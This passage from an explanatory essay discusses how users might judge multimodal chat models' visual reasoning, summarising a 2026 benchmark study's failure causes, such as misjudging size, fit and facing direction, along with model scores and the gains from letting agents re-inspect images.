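Testing a single app can't support or refute this belief, because the user has nothing to compare the app with. Gemini and the other chat models differ on rotated objects, which shows that the belief is false as a general rule.

Several lessons from studies of older classifiers need revising. Users can look up an object in the label list only if the model has one. Many conventional networks still fail on objects seen from unusual angles, but users can't assume that a newer model will. The idea that networks classify by texture rather than shape was too simple even for older ones. Testing each new model separately is still useful, including when an app replaces its model but keeps the same interface.

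Newer models share some weaknesses, but mostly in tasks that older classifiers could not attempt. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 multimodal models on 522 questions about photos and videos that people can answer from everyday experience, such as whether a car would fit between two parked ones. People answered 93.1% correctly, while the best model, GPT-6-astra, answered 53.6%. For photos alone, the figures were 94.1% and 55.6%.

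The researchers classified 8,573 wrong answers by cause. Overall, the most common causes were missing a decisive visual clue (21%) and misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role (20%). Errors about size and fit made up 12%, errors about which way something was facing another 12%, and errors about hidden quantities 7%, though these three dominated particular kinds of question.

| Kind of question | Most common cause of failure | Share of failures |
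|---|---|---|
| Can this object be used that way, or will it fit? | Size and fit | 62% |
| Can someone or something reach this place? | Size and fit | 56% |
| What is hidden from view? | Hidden quantity | 44% |
| What will happen next? | Facing direction | 42% |

When at least five models failed the same question, typically 80% of them failed for the same reason. A user who sees one model misjudge whether a sofa will fit through a door therefore has some reason to be careful with others. But the models' success rates still varied. On questions about reaching a place, GPT-6-astra scored 22% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 59%, although GPT-6-astra scored higher overall. The percentages imply only about 27 such questions, so chance may explain part of the gap.

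Guo and colleagues discarded questions that a close-up of the picture would answer, so these results don't measure how well the models name visible objects. A user who tests a chat model by asking it to name things may see it succeed repeatedly and then trust it to judge whether a wardrobe will fit in an alcove. Correctly naming a rare plant could be especially persuasive, given what Dreyfuss and Raux found about successes on tasks that are hard for humans. No study has yet tested this with photos, but the results on questions about size and fit suggest that such trust would often be misplaced.

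Asking a model to look again helps with some of these errors. Guo and colleagues ran four models as agents that could inspect the pictures repeatedly with software tools. On a subset of the questions, failures fell from 944 to 759. Errors about size and fit fell from 137 to 105, and those about facing direction from 117 to 93. Errors from treating things that overlap in the picture as if they were lined up in space hardly changed, going from 102 to 101. Zooming in does not restore the depth missing from a flat picture. Users can often test that kind of answer by stepping to one side and taking a second photo.
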